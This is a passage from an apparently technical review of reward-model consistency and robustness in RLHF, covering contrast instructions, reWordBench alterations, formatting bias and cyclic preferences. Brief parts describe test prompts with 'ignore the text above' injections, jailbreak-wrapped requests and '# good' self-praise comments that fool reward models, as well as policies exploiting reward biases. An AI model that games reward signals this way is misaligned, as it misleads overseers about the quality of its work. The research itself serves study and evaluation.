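Here $z$ is the combination being scored, and $z'$ runs over $z$ itself and the similar combinations. If $z$ scores 1 and has one neighbour with a similarity of 0.96 and a score of 2, the result is 1.49. On the translation data, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 reduced response consistency from 58.4% to 52.2%, probably because the average then included texts that looked similar but had different meanings.

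Unlike the first two methods, a third approach directly teaches the reward model that a different instruction needs a different response. Shen and colleagues took examples in the Contrast Instructions format from the training portion of each dataset and added them to the reward model's training data.

| Reward model (LLaMA-7B) | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 49.4% |
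| With ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% |
| With RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| With both | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| With contrast-format data | 64.2% | 62.9% |

Contrast-format data raised response consistency by 10.6 points. The table in Shen and colleagues gives 11.2, measured from the 53.0% scored by the reward model trained on all four datasets. Shen and colleagues call the improvement unfair because the reward model had been trained on data in the same format as the test. Even so, its consistency remained far below that of people. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, rising from 75.6% to 75.9% with ConvexDA and RewardFusion together and to 76.6% with contrast-format data.

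The first two methods did improve the ranking of responses in another test. Shen and colleagues compared reward scores with people's quality ratings for several responses to the same instruction, using the Twitter and RealSumm datasets. With both methods, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.36 to 0.42 on the other.

### Two policies on StackExchange

To find out whether the reward model's consistency affects the policy, Shen and colleagues trained two policies with PPO on StackExchange questions. Both started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and used the same settings, with an initial KL penalty of 0.2. One policy learned from the standard reward model, and the other from the reward model trained with contrast-format data. On StackExchange, the contrast-trained model had a response consistency of 60.9% and an instruction consistency of 58.4%, compared with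 50.1% and 48.2% for the standard model. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary StackExchange comparisons, at 67.3% for the standard model and 67.9% for the contrast-trained one.

Human raters then compared the policies' responses to 500 test questions. They preferred the policy trained on the more consistent reward model in 42.2% of comparisons and the other policy in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They also judged each response separately, and accepted it only if it dealt with the question, had no significant errors and contained nothing redundant.

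| | Policy from standard reward model | Policy from more consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses accepted | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Responses rejected | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Rater unsure | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

For relevance, usefulness and factuality, a "yes" counted as 100%, "partly" or "unsure" as 50% and "no" as 0%. Only usefulness improved clearly (p < 0.01). Both policies were weak on MT-Bench, a set of reasoning and instruction-following tasks that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

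Three more raters with a background in computer science repeated the assessment. They preferred the policy from the more consistent reward model by 43.2% to 31.8%, and accepted 50.0% of its responses compared with 45.8% of the other policy's, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on one group of raters. In both groups, though, raters also rejected slightly more of the favoured policy's responses. They were more certain about its responses than about the other policy's, mostly in its favour.

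Shen and colleagues say that a less consistent reward model makes the policy more likely to give inaccurate or less useful responses. Their ratings support the claim about usefulness, but factuality rose by only 0.9 points, even though the mix-ups in their examples, between additive and subtractive colours and between RAM and ROM, would be factual errors.

### Did consistency cause the improvement?

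The policy trained with one reward model was better than the policy trained with the other, but the experiment doesn't show that consistency made the difference, because the better reward model was also trained on extra data. A fair control would be a third reward model trained on the same number of additional ordinary comparisons. Shen and colleagues report no such control, and they trained no policy with ConvexDA or RewardFusion, which would have raised consistency without adding examples. They also report only one training run for each reward model. Reinforcement learning runs that differ only in random seed can produce quite different policies, and a second group of raters doesn't account for that variation.

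Training on many contrast-format pairs could also improve a reward model by weakening its dependence on features of the response alone, such as its length or bullet points. When the colour pair supplies one comparison for each question, each response wins once and loses once, so any such feature is on the winning side exactly as often as on the losing side. The policy might improve for that reason even if no user ever asked two similar questions.

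Shorter responses could account for part of the gain, since the raters were told to penalise redundant material. In the paper's examples about "lemonade", a Dell recovery partition, Salesforce and iPhone buttons, the policy from the more consistent reward model gave the shorter response. Asked whether "lemonade" is countable, it said that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. The policy from the standard reward model said that the word was uncountable and couldn't refer to a single glass, but then said that in a restaurant one would ask for "a lemonade". Shen and colleagues observe that the standard policy's responses tend to become less useful as they go on.

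Raters gave both policies about 92% for relevance, which also makes it doubtful that the standard policy often answered the wrong question. If a policy almost never answers a neighbouring question by mistake, low response consistency on such answers will do little damage.

### What the free constant implies

The two consistency measures also differ in how closely they relate to the policy. The argument below follows from the formulas for the loss and the ideal policy, but Shen and colleagues didn't test it.

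Suppose a reward model gives the colour responses these scores:

| Question | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive colours | 2 | 1 |
| Additive colours | 6 | 7 |

The reward model ranks the responses correctly for both questions, so its response consistency is perfect. But "cyan, magenta and yellow" scores 2 under its own question and 6 under the wrong one, which is a failure of instruction consistency. Subtracting 5 from both scores in the second row changes them to 1 and 2, which makes instruction consistency perfect as well. The subtraction only changes the free constant $C(x)$ of the additive question, so it affects neither the loss nor the ideal policy.

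The loss therefore doesn't determine instruction consistency, and the ideal policy is the same whether that consistency is high or low. Response consistency, by contrast, depends on score gaps within one prompt, which affect both the loss and the ideal policy. Shen and colleagues expected the standard reward model to do worse on instruction consistency because the loss never compares instructions. The free constant is a stronger reason, since even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt wouldn't determine instruction consistency.

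Instruction consistency can also miss a fault that the policy would learn. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to any response with bullet points. Instruction consistency compares the same response's scores under different instructions, so the 5 points cancel and the reward model can still be perfectly consistent. But a policy trained on this reward model would put bullet points in all its responses.

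The two measures are still related. The two response gaps in the table, (2 − 1) + (7 − 6), add up to 2, and so do the two instruction gaps, (2 − 6) + (7 − 1). The sums are always equal because they contain the same four scores with the same signs. If a reward model ranks the responses correctly under both questions, the sum is positive, so at least one of the two instruction comparisons must also be correct. Both are usually correct when similar instructions have similar constants, which is likely for a single network. This may be why contrast-format data raised both measures.

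Real training can also be more sensitive to the constants than the ideal policy is. In PPO, until the value model has learned the constants, even bad responses to a prompt with a high constant look better than expected. These errors average out over many responses, but they make the updates noisier, and PPO's clipping can prevent them from cancelling exactly. Shen and colleagues initialized their value model from the reward model, which probably gave it a good first estimate of the constants.

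Some implementations normalise rewards across a batch of many prompts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the constants added to each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. The overall standard deviation is about 3.2, and dividing by it shrinks the gaps within each prompt to less than a third of their size. If the KL penalty is unchanged, this has about the same effect as tripling β. GRPO avoids the problem by normalising rewards separately for each prompt.

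Researchers could easily test whether instruction consistency matters by picking a random constant for each prompt and adding it to all of the reward model's scores for that prompt. This would push instruction consistency towards 50% and leave response consistency unchanged. If a policy trained on the altered scores were as good as one trained on the originals, instruction consistency would not matter for that training algorithm.

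### Reward models that neglect the prompt

Later studies have looked at whether reward models use the prompt at all. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, and two of its training datasets. They replaced each prompt with randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset and recalculated the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

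They attribute this to the training data. There are far more possible responses than comparisons, so a given pair of responses usually occurs with only one prompt. A reward model can therefore reduce the loss by learning which response looks better in general, and nothing in the data penalises it for ignoring the prompt.

A random prompt is a less demanding test than a similar one, and its results are harder to interpret. If the new prompt asks for a soup recipe, neither colour response answers it, and it isn't obvious how far apart their scores should be. Contrast Instructions avoids this problem because one of the two responses is right for each swapped instruction.

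Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part. They define the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1, y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the full gap and the average is over prompts, weighted by how likely each prompt is given these two responses. Once the prompt-free gap has been subtracted, the reward model has no preference on average. Because the left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval.

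Suppose the two colour questions are the only prompts and are equally likely. A reward model scores "cyan, magenta and yellow" 3 points above "red, green and blue" for the subtractive question, and 1 point above it for the additive question. The prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. Changing the question moves the scores in the right direction, but the fixed 2-point advantage for "cyan, magenta and yellow" is larger than this effect, so the wrong answer to the additive question still scores higher. A near-chance score on Contrast Instructions therefore doesn't prove that the instruction has no effect on a reward model's scores.

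Mao and colleagues propose changing the order of training as a remedy. At each step, the reward model learns from comparisons with small prompt-free gaps, while those with large gaps go back into the pool for later. They report that this improved both the reward model's generalisation and the results of alignment with it.

The results differ in mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. They removed the question or replaced it with the wrong one, then used the scores for best-of-n sampling. The percentages below are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems.

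| Reward model | One sample, no reward model | Best-of-n, correct question | Best-of-n, no question | Best-of-n, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, n = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores the outcome, n = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores each step, n = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The reward models kept most of their benefit when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. But a written solution often repeats the numbers in the problem, so a reward model may be able to reconstruct much of the question from it. With the wrong question, the two Llama reward models gave worse results than using no reward model, so they must have been using the question when they had one.

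In Xu and colleagues' study, changing the numbers in a question altered the scores even more than swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The models in Shen and colleagues' study lacked this sensitivity to meaning. However, Xu and colleagues measured the size of the change but not its direction, and a good reward model should lower its score when new numbers make a solution wrong. Their reward models also learned from labels of "correct" and "incorrect" for single solutions, so they had no free constant. They did not train any policies.

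Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*, a study led by Google DeepMind, that if 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer than their rivals, a reward model can be 80% accurate by counting words. To prevent this, they combined each comparison with the responses from two other comparisons picked at random. The six responses form 15 pairs under the original prompt, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, one response was written for the prompt and is labelled the winner. In the other six, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties in the same way, to teach a reward model that bullet points deserve credit only in a response relevant to the question.

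The extra pairs raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard test. The researchers then used each reward model's preferences to train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reinforcement learning loop. The policy's MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31, and its length-corrected win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.46% to 52.49%.

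These gains are larger than those on StackExchange, and the policies were much stronger to begin with. The comparison has a similar weakness, since the better reward model again had both more data and a different kind of data, and its ordinary accuracy improved too. But it gives some support to the argument about the free constant, because training the RRM reward model to take account of the prompt was associated with a better policy even though instruction consistency isn't defined for that model. The model reads both responses together and predicts which one is better, so it gives no score to a single response.

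## Does the score stay the same when only the wording changes?

A reward model's score should change when the question changes, but not when only the wording does. Rewording robustness is the extent to which a model keeps its ranking of two responses when someone rewords both without changing which is better. A perfectly robust model can still miss changes in meaning. For example, a model that gave every response a score of 5 would be unaffected by rewording, but it would score zero on Contrast Instructions because it could never rank the right response above the wrong one.

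Robustness to rewording is also different from accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models as judges of a robot's performance. The models received the same record of the robot's movements with differently worded descriptions of the task. Some were accurate on average but changed their judgments with the wording, while others were consistent across paraphrases but systematically wrong.

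### Rankings instead of scores

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, built a test of rewording robustness by altering the items in RewardBench. Each item has a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. Writing the altered versions with a tilde, they expect a robust reward model to satisfy

$$\mathbf{1}\big[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)\big] = \mathbf{1}\big[r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) > r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l)\big]$$

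These tests compare rankings rather than raw scores because few changes leave quality exactly the same. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response keeps its meaning but makes it uglier, so a lower score may be fair. If both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher. Comparing rankings also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which may differ between a prompt and its paraphrase.

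The drawback is the same as with instruction consistency. If the reward model gives a fixed bonus for bullet points, the bonus cancels out when both responses have them, but a policy can still learn to get it by using bullet points.

### Twenty-eight alterations

reWordBench has 28 alterations in three groups. Nine are controlled, meaning that a fixed template produces them, for example by putting spaces around every punctuation mark. Ten are naturalistic and imitate the variation and noise in real text. One of these is a paraphrase by the language model Llama-3-70B, which turns "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". The other nine target programming, mathematics or safety.

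In RewardBench's mathematics items, the right solution happens to always give its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always gives it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore get every item right by detecting the box. In one alteration, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats.

The tests covered ten of the highest-ranked models on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which score one response at a time, and three were generative models, which read two responses and pick one. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Its starting accuracy varies because each alteration applies to different items.

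| Alteration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Random Twitter handle added | 92% | 90% |
| Typing errors with neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% | 73% |
| Better response put above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% |
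| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% | 22% |

The generative models had similar problems. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97% to 83% when the answer formats were swapped. The most accurate classifier on the unaltered items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations, so the original ranking of reward models is a poor guide to their accuracy on altered text.

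Changes in accuracy can understate how many rankings flip, because a flip from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. When Wu and colleagues added a random Twitter handle, the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 80%. This counts as no loss by their measure, although the handle changed at least 9% of the model's rankings.

### Which alterations preserve the ranking?

The comments added to the programs are hard to treat as a simple change of wording. They don't affect what the code does, so the right program is still right. But rankings were compared because both responses would suffer the same damage to their style, and here one program has "# bad" on every line while the other has "# good". All ten models did badly on this alteration, with accuracies between 10% and 63%. When both programs had "# bad" comments, most models lost 7 points or less. The models were therefore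 reacting to the difference between the comments, which makes this more a test of whether self-praise raises a response's score than a test of rewording. It is still relevant to policy training, since a policy can learn to add "# good" to its code.

The "ignore the text above" prompts are a more doubtful test. They leave both responses unchanged and put a copy of the better one above the user's instruction, so the better response repeats text that the user wanted ignored. A person would probably see that the answer is still right, but a lower score would not be unreasonable. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it was penalising the repetition.

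Eight alterations, including this one, change only the prompt. A reward model whose scores did not depend on the prompt would pass all eight. Two of them encode the prompt in a simple cipher, which mainly tests whether the model can decode it. Wu and colleagues' example of one cipher describes a shift of 13 letters, but the text is shifted by two. Four others put a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. On one of these, a generative model's accuracy fell from 91% to 8% because it began ranking harmful answers above refusals.

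Automatic rewriting can also change the meaning. Wu and colleagues converted text to audio and back to imitate speech recognition. In their example, this turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer names two animals. They checked a small number of rewrites by hand and found them reasonable, but they cannot guarantee that every rewrite kept the meaning. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points, and some of this loss may come from bad paraphrases. The swapped answer formats are cleaner evidence because the mathematics doesn't change.

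### Training a reward model on paraphrases

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single responses. They then minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating of response $y$, and $\tilde{y}$ is its paraphrase. The first term penalises a score that differs from the rating. The second penalises any gap between the scores of $y$ and $\tilde{y}$, and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, controls the strength of this second penalty.

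They compared this with ordinary data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another response with the same rating and replaces the second term with $(r(x, \tilde{y}) - s)^2$. Suppose the rating is 3 and the reward model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5. The loss is 0.5 with augmentation and 10.25 with paraphrase regularisation. If both versions score 2, the loss is 2 with augmentation and 1 with regularisation. Regularisation therefore penalises a consistent mistake much less than an inconsistent one. With a very large α, the reward model could reduce its loss by giving almost everything the same score.

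| RewardBench subset | Standard, unaltered | Standard, altered | Regularised, unaltered | Regularised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, a set of conversations with subtle differences between responses, regularisation reduced the drop in accuracy between unaltered and altered items from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of this reduction came from lower accuracy on the unaltered items, while accuracy on the altered items rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the regularised model was less accurate on both kinds of item, and its accuracy on the unaltered ones fell from 84.6% to 78.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety. They also argue that accuracy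 on altered items is the better guide to quality, since models can overfit to quirks of the original test.

Training on paraphrases helped most with alterations other than paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop from the other alterations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. Wu and colleagues see this as generalisation to alterations the model was not trained on. It could also mean that regularisation makes the scores less sensitive to the text in general, including to differences that matter, which would explain the lower accuracy on unaltered items. Testing the model on Contrast Instructions would help decide between these explanations.

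### Effects on the responses people see

Wu and colleagues tested the regularised reward model with best-of-64 sampling and with fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they used best-of-64 to choose a response to each of many prompts, trained the language model to imitate the chosen responses, and then drew one response from the trained model. They used Llama-3-70B to compare the outputs with those obtained using the standard reward model. The regularised model won in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%.

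Neither test used PPO or human raters. Best-of-64 keeps the output distribution within a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the original. The fine-tuned policy imitates that distribution, so it is unlikely to find the rare responses that cause overoptimisation. Llama-3-70B was also an awkward choice of judge, because it had written the paraphrases used to train the regularised model.

Language models often prefer longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. Responses chosen by the regularised reward model in best-of-64 sampling won 58% and 57% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, and responses from the policy fine-tuned with it won 52%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, which is too few to distinguish 52% from a tie. The evidence that the fine-tuned policy improved is therefore weak once length is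 controlled.

### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* criticises paraphrase training because a rewrite can accidentally change the content, and because paraphrases don't vary in the same ways as real responses. Its alternative, Crome, begins by having a language model list the qualities that make a response to a given question good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites responses to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Like RRM, which mixes in responses to other prompts, Crome also trains on ties between responses to an unrelated question. For a tie, the loss is

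$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.55 for a gap of 3 in either direction. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance, because any feature that still affects the scores under an unrelated question increases this loss.

With reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of 23 alterations in a reconstruction of reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues had not yet released. Much of its lead was greater accuracy overall. In a version that used the open model Gemma-3-27B to write the extra data, the three reward models compared as follows:

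| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome scores about 3 points higher than RRM on reWordBench, but it loses almost as much accuracy as RRM when the inputs change. Unlike paraphrase regularisation, though, Crome became more robust without losing average accuracy on the original test.

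The evidence about Crome's effect on outputs comes only from best-of-n sampling, so it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained against Crome with reinforcement learning. At n = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of comparisons and RRM's in 14%. At n = 32, it preferred Crome's in 45% and RRM's in 22%. The rest were ties. Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at both sizes, so its lead grew because the two reward models chose different responses more often.

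### Newer reward models and other languages

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten alterations lowered the confidence of 26 reward models by more than chance would explain. Confidence here means the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. On chat items, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, and translating the responses lowered that of 22. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code.

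Newer models were not clearly better. Translation lowered the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by 0.55 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.46 for the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model was also slightly more sensitive to synonyms.

A drop in the reward model's confidence affects the trained policy even when the ranking stays the same. If confidence falls from 90% to 70%, the score gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85, and the ideal policy moves towards the better response only as much as it would if β were 2.6 times as large. GRPO's rescaling would offset much of this, but it could not correct a reversed ranking.

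Results for other languages depend heavily on the translator. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judge models on items that combine text and images. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy was 68.8% with the best translator, 64.4% with a weaker one and 58.1% with the weakest. Bad translation can therefore make a judge look about 10 points less accurate, although the judges' ranking stayed the same.

According to *mR3* (2025), reward models trained only on English data led on RewardBench but did worse than others on multilingual tests. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperformed earlier models on RewardBench translated into 23 languages, while Zang and colleagues found that the same model lost confidence when the text was translated. The two findings about this model are compatible, because a model can be equally accurate in two languages while making its mistakes on different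 items.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that a judge model's verdicts can change with the language even when the model doesn't favour English. Some changes corrected a wrong verdict, while others introduced an error. The paper suggests that translation alters how fluent or specific a response seems, and that some judges then overlook a failure to follow the instruction.

### Formatting and policies trained by reinforcement learning

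A small amount of biased training data can make a reward model strongly favor certain formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 0.7% of the training pairs ranked a response in bold above the same response without it, and 1.4% did the same for lists. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Two training methods for removing such biases brought both figures close to 50%. Filtering out the biased pairs helped less and made the reward model noticeably worse on RewardBench.

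Researchers can also reduce formatting bias in a reward model that is already trained. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features, and suppresses the features it finds are linked to formatting. This raised accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points on items where the wrong response had the nicer formatting, and kept it stable where both responses had the same formatting.

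*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that phrasing typical of particular families of language models also affects the scores that leading reward models give. It warns that a policy might receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of the policy's own family.

Zang and colleagues trained policies with PPO to test whether a reward model's sensitivity to wording affects the trained policy. They chose five reward models with low sensitivity and five with high, and trained two policies on each, all starting from the same fine-tuned Llama3-8B. They trained one policy normally. For the other, they added noise such as typing errors to the prompts and steered the responses towards varied styles and formats. GPT-5 then compared the two policies, with instructions to ignore style, format and language. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the policy with altered training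 did against the normally trained one, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

Comparing two policies trained with the same reward model is a good design because it removes general differences in quality between reward models. But it measures only how much the altered training hurts, and a robust reward model might still produce a mediocre policy in both conditions. Choosing reward models from the two extremes also tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample.

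Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They measured how much the score falls on average when a program deletes a feature, such as headers, and leaves every other character alone. They call this the feature's price. They then retrained a reward model to raise or lower the prices of headers and bold text, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They did 54 reinforcement learning runs, using eight edited reward models, one unedited control and six starting policies.

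The change in price alone was an incomplete guide to the policy. It explained 50% of the change in formatting and length after 200 steps, and only 7% of the change in length. A better forecast came from

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

where $f$ is the amount of a feature in a response, $\Delta s$ is the change in its average, $\Delta r$ is the change in the response's reward, and κ is a fitted constant. The covariance is taken over several responses to the same prompt. If responses with many headers also tend to be long, a higher reward for headers will make the policy's responses longer. This forecast explained 82% of the change, and 75% when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the starting policies. These figures leave out two edits that raised the price of summaries and lowered that of headers, after which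 many responses grew until they hit the length limit.

Testing one feature at a time can also understate a bias. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. Either kind of formatting alone was apparently enough to get most of the increase in score.

In 200 steps, the policies moved only about a fifth to a quarter as far as the formula for the ideal policy implies. They still shifted toward the formatting that the reward favored, even though removing it would have left the words unchanged. More formatting didn't always mean lower quality. When Wang and colleagues switched to three better-trained reward models, formatting and length increased, and so did the scores from two stronger reward models used to measure quality. All the policies had 1.7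 billion parameters, and no human raters compared the responses.

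## Preferences that contradict one another

A judge model that ranks any two responses the same way under every rewording can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy trained on those verdicts has no best response to move towards. Human raters can also contradict one another and themselves. A judge model that checks responses against written rules can change its verdict depending on whether it is given one rule or the whole list.

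### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

If a reward model's scores reproduced the cycle, the gaps $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$ would all be positive, and so would their sum. But each score appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0$$

No such scores exist, however large the reward model or its dataset.

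Pooled preference data can contain a cycle even when each rater's preferences are consistent. If three raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens when a reward model has to fit cyclic preferences with one score per response. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two-thirds of comparisons, a perfect fit would need a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, for each preference. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08, but score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. If the dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair, the best compromise is to give A, B and C the same score. The reward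 model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could represent all three preferences correctly. The difference is only 0.06 because the preferences are weak. With 90% preferences around the cycle, it would be 0.37.

Equal scores leave the three responses in the same proportions as under the reference policy, so the preferences have no effect on policy training. The result is worse if the dataset doesn't cover all the pairs. Suppose raters compared only A with B and B with C. A reward model can fit those labels exactly by scoring A, B and C at 1.39, 0.69 and 0, but it then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two-thirds actually prefer C. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of writing A rather than C are about a million times those of the reference policy, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Which response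 the policy favours depends on which pairs the raters compared.

Dong and colleagues also consider the features on which a reward model bases its scores. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a vector, and two responses with the same vector must get the same score. They show that the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knows every preference exactly, splits into two parts:

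$$\text{excess loss} = \text{embedding loss} + \text{agreement cost}$$

The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the features don't capture. The agreement cost comes from preferences that are visible in the features but that no set of scores can reproduce. In the example, a crude feature treats A and C as identical. On average, people then seem indifferent between B and this merged response, so the cycle is hidden and all of the excess is embedding loss. With features that separate the three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle is visible and all of the excess is agreement cost. The total excess is the same in both cases.

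Dong and colleagues argue from this that richer features can make a reward model worse. In their experiments on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and types of sushi, the embedding loss fell as they added dimensions, the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest somewhere in between. But as long as the richer features keep every distinction that the cruder ones made, a reward model can leave the extra features unused and give the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't go up. The intermediate minimum probably has more to do with how the reward models were fitted than with cycles. The firmer result is that part of the loss will remain whatever features the developers choose.

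The analysis also covers training in rounds, in which developers train the policy towards high-scoring responses and then refit the reward model on the policy's new responses. Each round can make cycles rarer or more common, and nothing in the procedure favours making them rarer. The experiments measure how well rewards fit preferences, but don't test the quality of a trained policy's responses.

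### People who contradict themselves

Contradictions can come from a single person as well as from pooling, because one person may rate the same thing differently on two occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in PRISM's scores for chatbot responses and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated very similar items at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity with a sentence-embedding model, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms.

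| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs of ratings | Median rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Both rates need some caution. The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap may be correct. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

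The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports an average gap of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs differ by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce that figure. Yet in the 44 inconsistent cases where a rater scored exactly the same prompt and response twice, the average gap was 35 points.

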